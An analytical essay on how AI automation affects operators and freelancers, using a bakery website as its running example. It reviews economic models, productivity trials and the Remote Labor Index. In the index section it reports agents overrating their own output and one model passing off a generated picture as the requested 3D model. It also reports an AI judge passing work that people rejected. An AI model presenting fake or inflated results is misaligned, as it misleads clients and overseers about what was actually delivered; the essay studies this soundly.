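Even if somebody has to decide and answer for the work, that person doesn't have to operate the tool. The owner whose agent publishes the weekly posts by itself is one example. Accountability keeps an operator in place only if a law, a contract or the fear of an expensive mistake makes somebody intervene before the work goes out. A crane needs a careful operator because dropping its load could do serious damage, which a dull caption about rye bread would not.

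Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that clients will manage without experts. When the programming languages FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL appeared, there were hopes that ordinary people would soon write their own software. Narayanan and Kapoor say this never happened because software takes skilled judgement, which is harder to acquire than the syntax. This is persuasive for the chain's ordering system. But checking whether a page shows the right opening hours takes no engineering judgement, and the owner is better placed to do it than the freelancer.

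They think the sandwich describes most knowledge work, though software may be an unusually favorable example. An article in Inside Story argues that software engineers are far from representative, because their bargaining power lets them control whether and how they use AI tools. A freelancer who builds small websites has much less bargaining power, and can't make the bakery pay for careful deciding and checking if the owner doesn't want them.

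Some opponents go further and argue that AI is taking over the decide layer too. In *Agency and Agents*, Mollick (2026) writes that people no longer always have to decide what work to give an AI, as they once did even when it could work for hours. Theahura has yet to hear a reason why AI could not do any particular thing a person does, including managing other AIs. Narayanan and Kapoor's own concession about delegated decisions lends this view some support, and researchers can measure how many planning decisions people already leave to the tools.

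Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, allows that the general framework behind these arguments might stop holding after a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, but adds that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. A simple task could stop needing an operator even without such a discontinuity. A model that has learned from thousands of bakery websites can make a decent guess about whether to show prices, and it can ask the owner which inbox should receive the orders, as the freelancer used to. The owner would still have to say whether the bakery will deliver cakes to the next town, and even a better model can't find the answer if the owner hasn't decided.

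## The economists' view that it depends on the last human step and on demand

Suppose an agent can build the bakery's whole page, and a person only has to decide whether the bakery delivers to the next town. In economists' models of automation, demand for that person's work can rise or fall, depending on whether the task still needs a human step and on how much more of the work customers buy once it gets cheaper.

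In May 2026 Amodei gave a hopeful version of this view, saying that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone does the other 10%. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the economist Joshua Gans asks when the remaining 10% becomes a better job and when the job merely shrinks. Lawyers who no longer review routine documents might spend the time on strategy and attract more clients, or there might be less legal work to do and fewer lawyers needed to do it.

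### A job as a bundle of tasks

Most of this work starts from the task model in Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). In this model, a job is a bundle of tasks, and technology changes who or what performs each one. When machines take over some tasks, demand for labour falls (the displacement effect). Production also gets cheaper, so customers may buy more, which would raise demand for the tasks people still do. New tasks also appear in which people have the advantage (the reinstatement effect). Overall, demand for labour can rise or fall. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

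The bakery's freelancer might work 40 hours a week, with 25 spent writing code and captions and 15 spent talking to clients and checking. If an agent takes over the code and captions, but writing standing instructions for clients' agents adds five hours of new work, the same clients provide 20 hours of work a week. The freelancer then needs twice as many clients to stay fully employed.

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) distinguish a task, such as reviewing contracts, from an instance of it, such as reviewing one contract. AI takes on work one instance at a time, and each instance goes to whichever is cheaper, a person or a machine. The bakery's agent might write Monday's post about the rye loaf while the owner still writes the one about a death in the family.

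Across tasks, they assume that people and machines complement each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, so buyers can't easily replace one task with more of another. If AI makes one of two equally expensive tasks a hundred times cheaper, spending on it falls to a tenth of spending on the task that AI hasn't made cheaper. But within a single instance, people and machines are perfect substitutes, so once a machine is cheaper there too, the person gets nothing.

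### Why the last human step gains value and then loses it

The economist Michael Kremer named his 1993 O-ring model of production after the faulty rubber seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In the model, the qualities of all the tasks multiply, so one bad task spoils the rest, as a broken order form spoils a beautiful web page. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the idea to a worker who has a fixed amount of time to divide among the tasks that machines haven't taken.

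*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay by two economists, goes through the algebra. A worker has h hours for n tasks, and each task's quality is the worker's productivity, a, times the hours spent on it. If machines take over k of the tasks at quality θ, then

output before = (a × h/n)ⁿ

output after = θᵏ × (a × h/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

Suppose the freelancer has five hours for five tasks and a is 1. Each task gets an hour and has quality 1, so output is 1. If machines do four of the tasks at the same quality, the freelancer can spend all five hours on the last one, and output rises to 5. Even if the machines' quality is only 0.7, output rises to 1.2. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* calls this the focus effect, and it is why automating most of a job can raise the pay of the person who does the rest.

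The same arithmetic shows how the gain ends. Suppose the machine could also do the fifth task, at the same quality as the other four. Keeping the freelancer on that task then adds θ⁴ × (5 − θ) to output:

| Machine quality on every task | Output added by keeping the person |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 48 |
| 3 | 162 |
| 4 | 256 |
| 4.5 | 205 |
| 5 | 0 |

The freelancer does the same work in every row. The value of that work rises through most of the rows because the tasks around it are done better, then collapses as the machine catches up on the last task. Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, similarly concludes that, across whole economies, automating some steps of a complex task raises demand for the remaining human work, while automating all of them lowers it. High pay for operators is therefore poor evidence that their role will last. Gans adds that once full automation becomes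 credible, an employer has an alternative to the worker, so pay becomes harder to predict even while the worker's contribution grows.

Quality in this model has no ceiling. That assumption fits surgery or rocket seals better than a caption about rye bread, which won't be five times as good after five hours of attention as after one. For low-effort work, the rise in the table should be much smaller, but the drop to zero at the end is the same.

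In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls such steps weak links and gives an example of one that might survive. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. Deciding where the bakery delivers is the same kind of weak link.

However, being better than AI at a step doesn't always protect the person who does it. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model a job as a sequence of steps. A firm can let AI run several neighbouring steps as a chain, with a person checking only the final output. Giving a middle step back to a person breaks the chain and adds another point where someone has to check AI's work.

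For instance, an agent writes a caption, chooses a photograph and formats the post, succeeding at these steps 95%, 90% and 95% of the time. Each check costs $5 of the owner's time, and the agent repeats its work for free until the result passes. Choosing the photograph costs $4 if the owner does it and an average of $5.56 in checks if the agent does. But if the owner chooses it, the caption and the formatting each need their own check, and the post costs an average of $14.53. If the agent does all three steps, the owner checks only the finished post, and the average cost is $6.16.

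Some evidence suggests that firms already behave this way. Demirer and colleagues found that AI does the same kind of step more often in workflows where it also does the neighbouring steps. They had to use a language model to put each occupation's tasks in order, but the pattern also appeared in business processes that practitioners had documented. In their economic model, better AI may change little for a while and then replace several human steps at once, when a longer chain becomes worthwhile. The model can't show an operator disappearing entirely, because it assumes that a person checks the end of every chain.

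Employers' incentives also point towards jumps. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives an example in which automating a task costs $10 million. An employer who spends this while 19 other human tasks remain still needs the worker, but one who automates the last task saves the whole wage. Jobs with few tasks are therefore most at risk, and the essay presents truck drivers as more at risk than management consultants. A software company could spend the $10 million once and sell a caption-writing tool to every bakery, even though no single bakery would spend that much to avoid writing captions.

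### When cheaper work means more work

If each person can make ten times as many web pages, the number of jobs for page builders grows only if customers want more than ten times as many pages. The price elasticity of demand, e, measures how strongly purchases respond to price. When e is 2, a 1% price cut raises sales by about 2%.

Suppose productivity rises by a factor m and the price falls in proportion, to 1/m of what it was. Customers then buy mᵉ times as much. Each worker makes m times as much, so the number of workers changes by a factor of

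mᵉ ÷ m = mᵉ⁻¹.

With a tenfold rise in productivity:

| Elasticity of demand (e) | Amount sold, compared with before | Employment, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 times | 0.1 times |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 0.32 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 1 times |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 3.2 times |

So the same tool can triple employment in one trade and cut it by two-thirds in another. Optimists often cite the case in the last row as Jevons' paradox, named after the economist who observed in 1865 that using coal more efficiently could increase the total amount burned. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) gives two conditions for the paradox to help workers: demand must respond strongly to price, and human skill must remain a necessary complement to what the machine does.

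The second condition is easy to forget because it isn't in the formula. If the task stops needing a person, it employs nobody, whatever the elasticity. But when e is above 1, the formula still predicts more and more workers as productivity rises.

The assumption about prices matters nearly as much. Suppose a $300 web page consists of $240 of labour and $60 of hosting and other costs that AI doesn't reduce. A tenfold rise in productivity cuts the labour cost to $24 and the price to $84, so the price falls by a factor of 3.6 instead of 10. If the elasticity of demand is 1.5, sales rise less than sevenfold, and employment falls by about a third even though demand is elastic.

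Elasticity can also change as prices fall. Cheaper pages might first attract many small businesses without one, but once every bakery has a page, a further price cut sells very few. The elasticity of demand for web pages is also not the same as the elasticity of demand for freelancers. If business owners use the cheaper tool to make their own pages, the number of pages rises but freelancers sell none of them.

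### Co-workers and co-pilots

Which people gain from AI may depend on whether it can work by itself. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, compare AI co-workers, which do work themselves and can pass what they can't solve to somebody else, with AI co-pilots, which only advise a person doing the work.

In their model, people differ in how much they know. Each person solves the problems they know enough to solve and takes harder ones to a more knowledgeable "solver", whose time is limited. AI has a fixed level of knowledge, and firms can run many copies of it.

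Co-pilots help the least knowledgeable people most, because they answer hard questions without competing for the routine work. The largest gains from co-workers go to the most knowledgeable people, because co-workers do the routine work cheaply and leave experts to handle exceptions. A person who knows exactly as much as an AI co-worker always loses income. Total output is higher with co-workers, since an economy that allows only co-pilots leaves some computing power idle. A government that restricts AI to advising people would therefore reduce inequality at the expense of some output.

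The effect also depends on how much knowledge the AI has. An AI co-worker with about as much knowledge as today's routine workers moves people towards solving hard problems, but one with as much as today's experts moves some experts back into routine work. If the AI can solve every problem, even the most knowledgeable people are worse off.

Ide and Talamàs use the distinction to explain why experiments with AI assistants often find that novices gain most, even though advertisements for entry-level office jobs fell after ChatGPT's release. They argue that the experiments tested co-pilots, while employers were treating AI more like a basic co-worker. This explanation is plausible, but they say researchers still need to estimate the two effects separately.

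A coding agent that builds the bakery's page under the freelancer's direction falls between the two, because it does the production work but a person has to start it and accept the result. Garicano's definition in *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (2025) fits this case better. It classes AI as non-autonomous if each piece of work needs a human input somewhere, whether judgement, accountability or a physical act. Garicano gives the example of radiology, where some models beat radiologists on certain benchmarks by 2017. Varied real-world cases and legal liability kept a person involved in every scan, and by 2025 radiologists' pay had reached a record high.

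Ide and Talamàs also assume that there is always more work to do than computing power to do it. Garicano drops this assumption and concludes that if AI is autonomous and computing power exceeds the supply of worthwhile problems, everyone who knows less than the AI loses their work. Experts keep only the problems the AI can't solve, and there are fewer of those as the AI improves.

A third condition has to hold before this happens. Garicano calls the cost of turning a vague need into a job that AI can do the packaging cost. It covers specifying the job, supplying the data, verifying the result and making it safe to pay for. If this cost is lower than the value of the AI's work, businesses keep creating more of these jobs until computing power is scarce again, and human time still earns a wage, though it could be very low.

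Packaging is almost exactly what the operator does. If a caption is worth $4 to the bakery but takes $6 of the owner's time to request and check, the bakery won't order it, even if the AI is free. If the cost of packaging falls to $1, the bakery might order a caption every day. That could still hurt operators, because the easiest way to make packaging cheaper may be to use less of their time.

### The race between doing and checking

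Garicano treats packaging as one fixed cost. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) focus on the checking part of packaging and ask how its cost changes as the cost of doing the work falls. Quispe and Xu cite this comparison as a basis for the checking cost in their model of coding agents.

For each task, the two costs are roughly

cost to automate = complexity of the task ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)

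cost to check = checker's wage × time until errors show ÷ checker's experience.

The first cost keeps falling because computing power and knowledge keep growing, but human time doesn't grow and experience takes years to build. Hiring a more experienced checker may not help, because one with four times the experience who charges five times as much raises the cost of a check by a quarter.

Comparing the two costs gives four zones, shown here with examples from the bakery:

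| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone: an order form that either sends an email or doesn't | Runaway Risk Zone: a year of posts that may slowly put customers off |
| **Hard to automate** | Human Artisan Zone: photographing this morning's loaves | Pure Tacit Zone: judging whether the town will still like the bakery in ten years |

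Catalini and colleagues predict that the gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to check will widen. Useful output will then depend on how much work is checked, however much the agents produce. They expect firms to be tempted to release unchecked work, because firms keep the savings while others bear part of the damage. Pay for measurable work will fall towards the cost of computing, even for work that once took a lot of training. Junior staff will get less of the routine practice that makes people good at checking, and an AI that checks another AI's work will miss the errors both tend to make.

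The model could also explain why chat, images and short pieces of code were the first AI products to catch on, since a person can judge them in seconds. The bakery's page and posts are also quick to judge, which would make them early candidates for AI.

The paper's claim that checking still needs people is partly true by definition. Once somebody turns a check into a measurement, such as an automatic test of the order form, it counts as execution in the model, so human checking covers only what nobody has yet learned to measure. The practical question is how much of a given task that is, which the model doesn't estimate. The paper also predicts that AI will transform the world economy within 12 to 24 months of February 2026, but that forecast doesn't come from its equations.

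### What the models imply for small jobs

A small job has few steps, so one agent can often run them as a single chain. If a mistake would do almost no harm, the client can also skip the final check, the one human step that Demirer and colleagues assume will stay.

The cost of packaging is also large relative to the value of a small job. Two minutes of the owner's time at $60 an hour cost $2, which is half the value of a $4 caption but trivial next to a $20,000 ordering system. The owner therefore has a strong reason to replace weekly requests with one standing instruction, which would be operator displacement.

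This needn't be job displacement, because the freelancer may find enough other work to stay busy. Economists can't use the models to estimate how likely that is without measuring demand separately for pages and for freelancers.

They also need to know how much the human step still adds, which standard tests of AI rarely measure. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, point out that most benchmarks compare an AI alone with a person alone. If an agent scores 90% and a freelancer 80%, those scores don't show whether the two together would reach 97% or 85%. At 97%, the freelancer would still be adding something that clients could pay for.

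Even good employment data can mislead if it mixes people who do the work with people who judge it. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) shows that a statistical estimate covering both groups can make AI look like a complement to human labour in general. This could happen even if AI were replacing the people who write captions and benefiting only the people who approve them.

The scenarios of Korinek and colleagues show how much depends on these missing numbers. They run one set of equations with different assumptions about how many tasks AI affects, how fast firms adopt it, how much it automates work instead of augmenting it, and how many new tasks appear. In the mildest scenario, AI raises unemployment by 0.1 percentage points by 2030. In the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. They do not assign a probability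 to either scenario.

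## How much faster people work with AI tools

Researchers have measured many times how much a person gains from an AI tool. They give the tool to some people and not others, or allow it on some tasks and not others, and compare the results. These studies measure augmentation. In all of them, somebody directed the tool or decided what to do with its output, so they don't show what the tool would have done on its own.

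### Support desks and offices

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied a large customer support operation that introduced an AI assistant in stages, so they could compare staff who had it with staff still waiting for it. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that those with the assistant resolved about 14% more issues per hour, and that the most skilled gained less than the rest. The assistant was a first-generation tool, which only proposes text.

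One reason weaker staff gain more may be that they follow the AI's suggestions more often. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that in a field experiment at Alibaba, the weakest fifth of customer service staff followed the suggestions 39% of the time and the strongest fifth only 18%, presumably because the strongest already knew what to write.

In general office work the gains were smaller. Between September 2023 and October 2024, Microsoft and 66 large firms ran a six-month trial with 7,137 workers. A random half of them got Copilot, an assistant built into their email, document and meeting software. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) found that people who used it spent about two hours a week less on email, or 5% of a 40-hour week, with no wider change in the tasks they did. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), an earlier report on 56 of the firms, found that workers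 with Copilot replied to as many email conversations as their colleagues, so the time saved didn't come from ignoring email. Meetings are harder for one worker to shorten because they involve other people, and time spent in them fell at some firms and rose at about as many others.

The consumer goods company Procter & Gamble tested whether AI could stand in for a colleague. The experiment, reported in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, randomly assigned 791 of its professionals to work on real product problems alone or in pairs, with or without a tool based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from the commercial side and one from research and development. People working alone with AI did as well as pairs without it. The AI made up for the second person, while the first still directed it. A firm could respond by putting one person on each problem instead of two, which might eliminate jobs even though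 every problem still has a person directing the AI.

### Programmers, from 2025 to now

Programmers' results vary much more. In an early experiment described in *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), developers with GitHub Copilot finished a small, well-defined task in 56% less time. A trial with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large firm found an average gain of 26%. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), junior developers got most of that gain, and senior developers who knew their code gained little or nothing.

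*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR ran in the first half of 2025, only with developers who knew their code well. The 16 developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. They did 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

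The developers took 19% longer to finish tasks with AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

People soon cited the result as if it applied to AI coding in general. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one participant finds it plausible for certain tasks and the models of early 2025, but objects to applying it more broadly. The developer also says the result made them less sure about later speed-ups.

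Lijo reanalysed the 246 tasks and found a slowdown of 19% or 24% with AI, depending on the averaging method. Each task was done only once, either with AI or without it, so nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way. Lijo calculated that AI could have helped on as few as 3% of the tasks or as many as 82%.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, by which time agents such as Claude Code were spreading. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, and together they did more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February:

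| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 who returned, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. Other developers refused to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. The trial therefore probably missed the developers and tasks that AI speeds up most, and METR thinks the true speed-up is larger than its estimates. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), found speed-ups from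 5% to 25%, depending on the tasks and developers.

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) is the largest of these studies from 2026, though it isn't a randomised trial. It followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers from January to April. Early adopters of Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI merged 24% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program, which are merged once the team accepts them) than the researchers' model predicted they would have without the agents.

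Engineers chose whether to adopt the agents, so the adopters may have been about to speed up anyway. As a check, the researchers reran the analysis as if the rollout had come three months earlier and found no gain. The 24% is on top of any gain from older versions of Copilot, which the company had offered for years. The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells one of the two tools, as they disclose.

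By November 2026 METR had found a way around developers' reluctance to work without AI, which was to give everyone AI and compare models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned each person one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. People with the newer model, Fable 5, got as far in about 4.4 hours as people with Opus 4.6 did in eight. This result can't be converted into a gain over working without AI, but it suggests that an early-2026 figure for that gain may already be too low.

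The slowdown of 2025 is no longer a good guide to how AI affects programmers' speed. Agents now very likely make experienced programmers faster, probably by more than METR measured in late 2025. It is hard to say how much more, because the programmers who could best show it no longer want to work without AI.

### Why the measures disagree

Better trials alone wouldn't settle how much faster people work with AI tools, because researchers don't agree on what to measure. Wittig and Mailach's *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026) found 187 different measures in research on AI coding assistants and productivity, and a typical study uses five of them.

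The amount of code is the easiest to count and gives some of the largest figures. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company itself calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. Other measures at the same company are much lower:

| Measure at Anthropic | Gain |
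|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day | 8 times |
| Research staff's own estimate of their output (median of 130) | about 4 times |
| Pace at which its models improve at well-defined tasks | about 2 times |

The last figure is METR's and covers the whole company's progress, not one person's speed. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that it could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the tests. Outsiders can't check it properly either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that the eightfold rise in code implies that individual researchers are more than twice as productive, though this depends on standard economic assumptions about how they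 respond when code becomes easier to produce.

Some of the extra code is useful work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that nearly eliminated one class of errors, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. But Anthropic probably wouldn't have had an engineer spend four years on those fixes, so Claude didn't save the company four years of work.

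METR (2026) has an example that shows how much this matters, which works just as well for the bakery's freelancer. Suppose a proposal to a new client takes an hour and a web page takes five. In ten hours, the freelancer writes five proposals and builds one page. AI then cuts a page to one hour, and the freelancer does five of each. If the value of the work is the square root of proposals times pages, there are three honest answers to how much AI helped:

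| Comparison | Without AI | With AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours for the old work (5 proposals, 1 page) | 10 | 6 | 1.7 times |
| Value produced in ten hours | 2.2 | 5 | 2.2 times |
| Hours for the new work (5 proposals, 5 pages) | 30 | 10 | 3 times |

A freelancer gets the highest estimate of the speedup by asking how long this week's work would have taken by hand, even though they wouldn't have made four of the pages without AI. The estimates fall in this order as long as people know how much AI helps with each task and choose their work accordingly. The 2025 trial gives some reason to doubt that they do.

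Self-reports show a similar gap. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers early in the year, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. Even these lower estimates may be too high. Seven people gave at least two answers of tenfold or more. METR could check the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

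Finished work is harder to count than code. METR found that project maintainers would reject about half of the agent-written fixes that pass the tests in the human-vetted version of SWE-bench, so a count of passing fixes would be about twice the number usable without more work.

The gain also depends on how well people know the code. Somebody with five years on a project may fix a bug in less time than it takes to explain it to a tool, while a newcomer would first have to find the right file. That would explain both METR's first result and the larger gains of junior developers, but the pattern doesn't always hold. Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that at Microsoft, both the newest and the longest-serving engineers gained more from agents than those in between. The bakery's page is new, small and of a familiar kind, so it is more like the task in the early Copilot experiment than a mature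 project, and the freelancer may well gain more than METR's developers did.

Finally, people can save time by letting mistakes through. Lijo cites an experiment in which consultants got a task chosen to lie just beyond what the AI did well. Those with AI finished sooner but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. Lijo proposes reporting the two effects together, as

break-even cost of an error = time saved per task ÷ extra errors per task.

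If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but adds three errors per hundred tasks, it saves time overall as long as each error takes less than 600 minutes to fix. At $60 an hour, that much work costs $600. The tool would therefore be worth using for the bakery's page, where a failure costs $200, but would lose far more than it saves on the payment system, where a failure costs $50,000.

### What a speed-up means for the operator

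If a freelancer builds a page in one hour instead of ten, the work has shrunk by 90%, but someone still has to put in the remaining hour. One senior developer at Microsoft reported that coding assignments often took five to ten prompts to clarify what was wanted, and several more to report errors. Each round lasted ten to fifteen minutes, which the developer spent on other work. An agent like this frees up a good part of the day but still needs an operator.

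A speed-up can even prolong the operator's role, because it makes the operator's work cheaper. In the earlier example, the bakery stopped paying $15 for a check of its page once a better model made the check worth only $6. If a tool helps the freelancer test the page in five minutes, the check costs $5 and is worth paying for again.

Small speed-ups don't prove that a task needs an operator, either. When OpenAI announced GDPval, its test of AI on professional tasks, it said the best models could complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. Lijo notes that the GDPval paper put the gain from GPT-5, a 2025 model, at only 1.12 to 1.39 times. Unlike OpenAI's figure, that range includes the time an expert spends reviewing every result and redoing the ones that fail. Even if GPT-5 had never failed, reviewing everything would have limited the gain to 3.6 times.

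Almost all the remaining time in that calculation is the expert's. If most of the results needed redoing, the expert is indispensable and the small gain is a fair measure of the tool, but if nearly all were good enough, the expert is the main thing slowing the work down.

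## Whether AI can finish a whole job alone

To learn how often an AI's work is good enough when nobody directs it, researchers give an agent the instructions and files that a freelancer received, leave it to work, and ask whether a client would pay for the result. The best-known test of this kind is the Remote Labor Index, which the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released in October 2025. The best agent at the time completed 2.5% of the projects. By November 2026 the top score was 41.3%.

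### How the Remote Labor Index works

To build the test in *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork, a site where clients hire people for online work, and bought samples of jobs the freelancers had already done. They started with 550 projects and kept 240, in 23 fields. Each project has a brief, any files that came with it, and the work that the professional delivered. One client wants an engagement ring redesigned around a stone with a different cut, and another wants a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

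An agent gets the brief and the files but no further help. Three people separately compare its work with the professional's, and the majority decides whether it passes. The agent's version passes if it satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The researchers had tried scoring each project against a detailed checklist, but a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional.

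The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because almost all the agents' work failed in 2025. Two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% of the projects would agree 95% of the time. The evaluators' agreement matters more now that agents pass far more often, and Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the agents' work became more complex.

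### A year of scores

| Date | Best agent so far | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

For the first eight months, the index's results looked good for operators. Udari Madhushani Sehwag, who worked on the index at Scale AI, said in June 2026 that agents "can do augmentation, but not automation as of now" (Dunham, 2026, *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*). She advised employers to base decisions on existing proof rather than projections. The advice was reasonable, but the top score nearly quadrupled within weeks.

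The July figure came from an incomplete run. US export controls interrupted the test of Fable 5 after 218 of the 240 projects, as the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports. If the model had failed all 22 missing projects, its rate would still have been 14.6%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now puts the rate at 15.8%, which would be 38 successes in 240 projects.

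The November score, which corresponds to about 99 projects, is in the results table of Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. In *The Looming Labor Cliff*, Hinchcliffe (2026) gives the scores of two competitors, 21.3% for Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Hinchcliffe adds that the top score has doubled about every three months, but warns against extending that trend. The trend can't last much longer in any case, because two more doublings would take the score past 100%.

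Not all of the rise came from better models, because the test conditions changed too. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists a limit of $30 per project for the original agents. In July 2026, most agents could spend $50 and Fable 5 could spend $150. The Center for AI Safety gave Fable 5 more because it costs more per unit of text, and a lower limit would have cut off too many projects. The higher limit therefore didn't let Fable 5 do three times as much work as the other agents, but the comparison still isn't quite even. Each agent also had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and, where a project needed one, a powerful graphics chip.

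The July agents also worked in what the Center for AI Safety calls a worker-critic loop. A worker agent produces the files, and a critic agent opens them, takes screenshots and compares them with the brief, as a demanding client would. The worker then revises, and the loop repeats until the critic approves the work or the money runs out. The critic is needed because worker agents tend to overrate their own output. It takes over the part of the operator's job that Mollick did when he rejected the joyless version of his literature course.

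Nobody has published how much the loop, the budgets and the models each contributed to the jump from 4.17%. This hardly matters to a client, since anyone can add a critic to an agent, but it makes the trend a poor measure of how fast the models themselves are improving.

A budget of $150 is also a lot to spend on a $200 job. If Fable 5 had used its whole budget on every project, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, compared with an average of $633 for a professional to do a project. At Fable 5.2's success rate and the same budget, each acceptable result would cost about $360. Most attempts presumably cost less than the limit, but these figures leave out the cost of having someone find the good results among the bad ones.

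### How the failures divide

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the failures of the 2025 agents using about 400 evaluations. Some deliverables had more than one problem:

| Problem | Share of deliverables |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete | 35.7% |
| Corrupt, empty or unusable files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies between files | 14.8% |

Many of these failures would be obvious to any client. For one brief that specified an eight-minute video, the agent delivered eight seconds. A house looked different from one picture to the next. Other failures were less clear-cut, such as web games that worked but looked amateurish. Mazeika and colleagues traced many of the failures to agents' inability to check their own work, especially where checking required looking at the work and clicking through it, as in architecture, games and web development.

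By July 2026 the problems were harder to see. Fable 5's ring looked much better than earlier attempts, but on closer inspection the prongs holding the stone were crude. None of the three Fable 5 projects that the Center for AI Safety displayed would have passed as finished work. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was a malformed block.

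The fake bathroom also shows why people still judge the index. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens both versions in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the agent's. It adjusted the judge until its overall pass rate for four older models matched the human one, about 3%. Then it tried the judge on two newer models:

| Model | Passed by people | Passed by the AI judge |
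|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

People must therefore have rejected at least 65% of the GPT-5.5 projects that the AI judge passed, and at least 56% of the Opus 4.8 projects it passed. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it can help researchers compare them. But a client who used it to decide which projects to accept would have paid mostly for unacceptable work.

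The Center for AI Safety's explanation is that judging a project takes the same skills as doing it. To catch the fake bathroom, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect the shape, and agents were still bad at using such software. The critic in the worker-critic loop presumably had the same problem. A one-page website is easier to inspect because a judge needs only a browser. The error might be much smaller there, but the experiment didn't measure that.

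### What a low score says about small jobs

The index leaves out projects that require talking to the client or working in a team, and projects whose results take time to appear, such as improving a site's position in search results. It also leaves out back-end development, the programming of the parts of a site that visitors don't see, because evaluators couldn't easily judge it on their web platform.

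The index's briefs are also unusually complete. The freelancer who had finished the job supplied the brief and the files, and the researchers went back to them if anything was missing. So before the agent starts, somebody has already decided details such as whether the bakery's page should show prices. An agent would probably succeed less often if it had to work from the owner's first message and couldn't ask anything.

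In another respect, the index is stricter than a bakery owner might be. An agent fails if its work is slightly worse than a professional's, even if it costs a small fraction of the price. The owner might accept a page that is a bit plainer than the freelancer's but costs $5.

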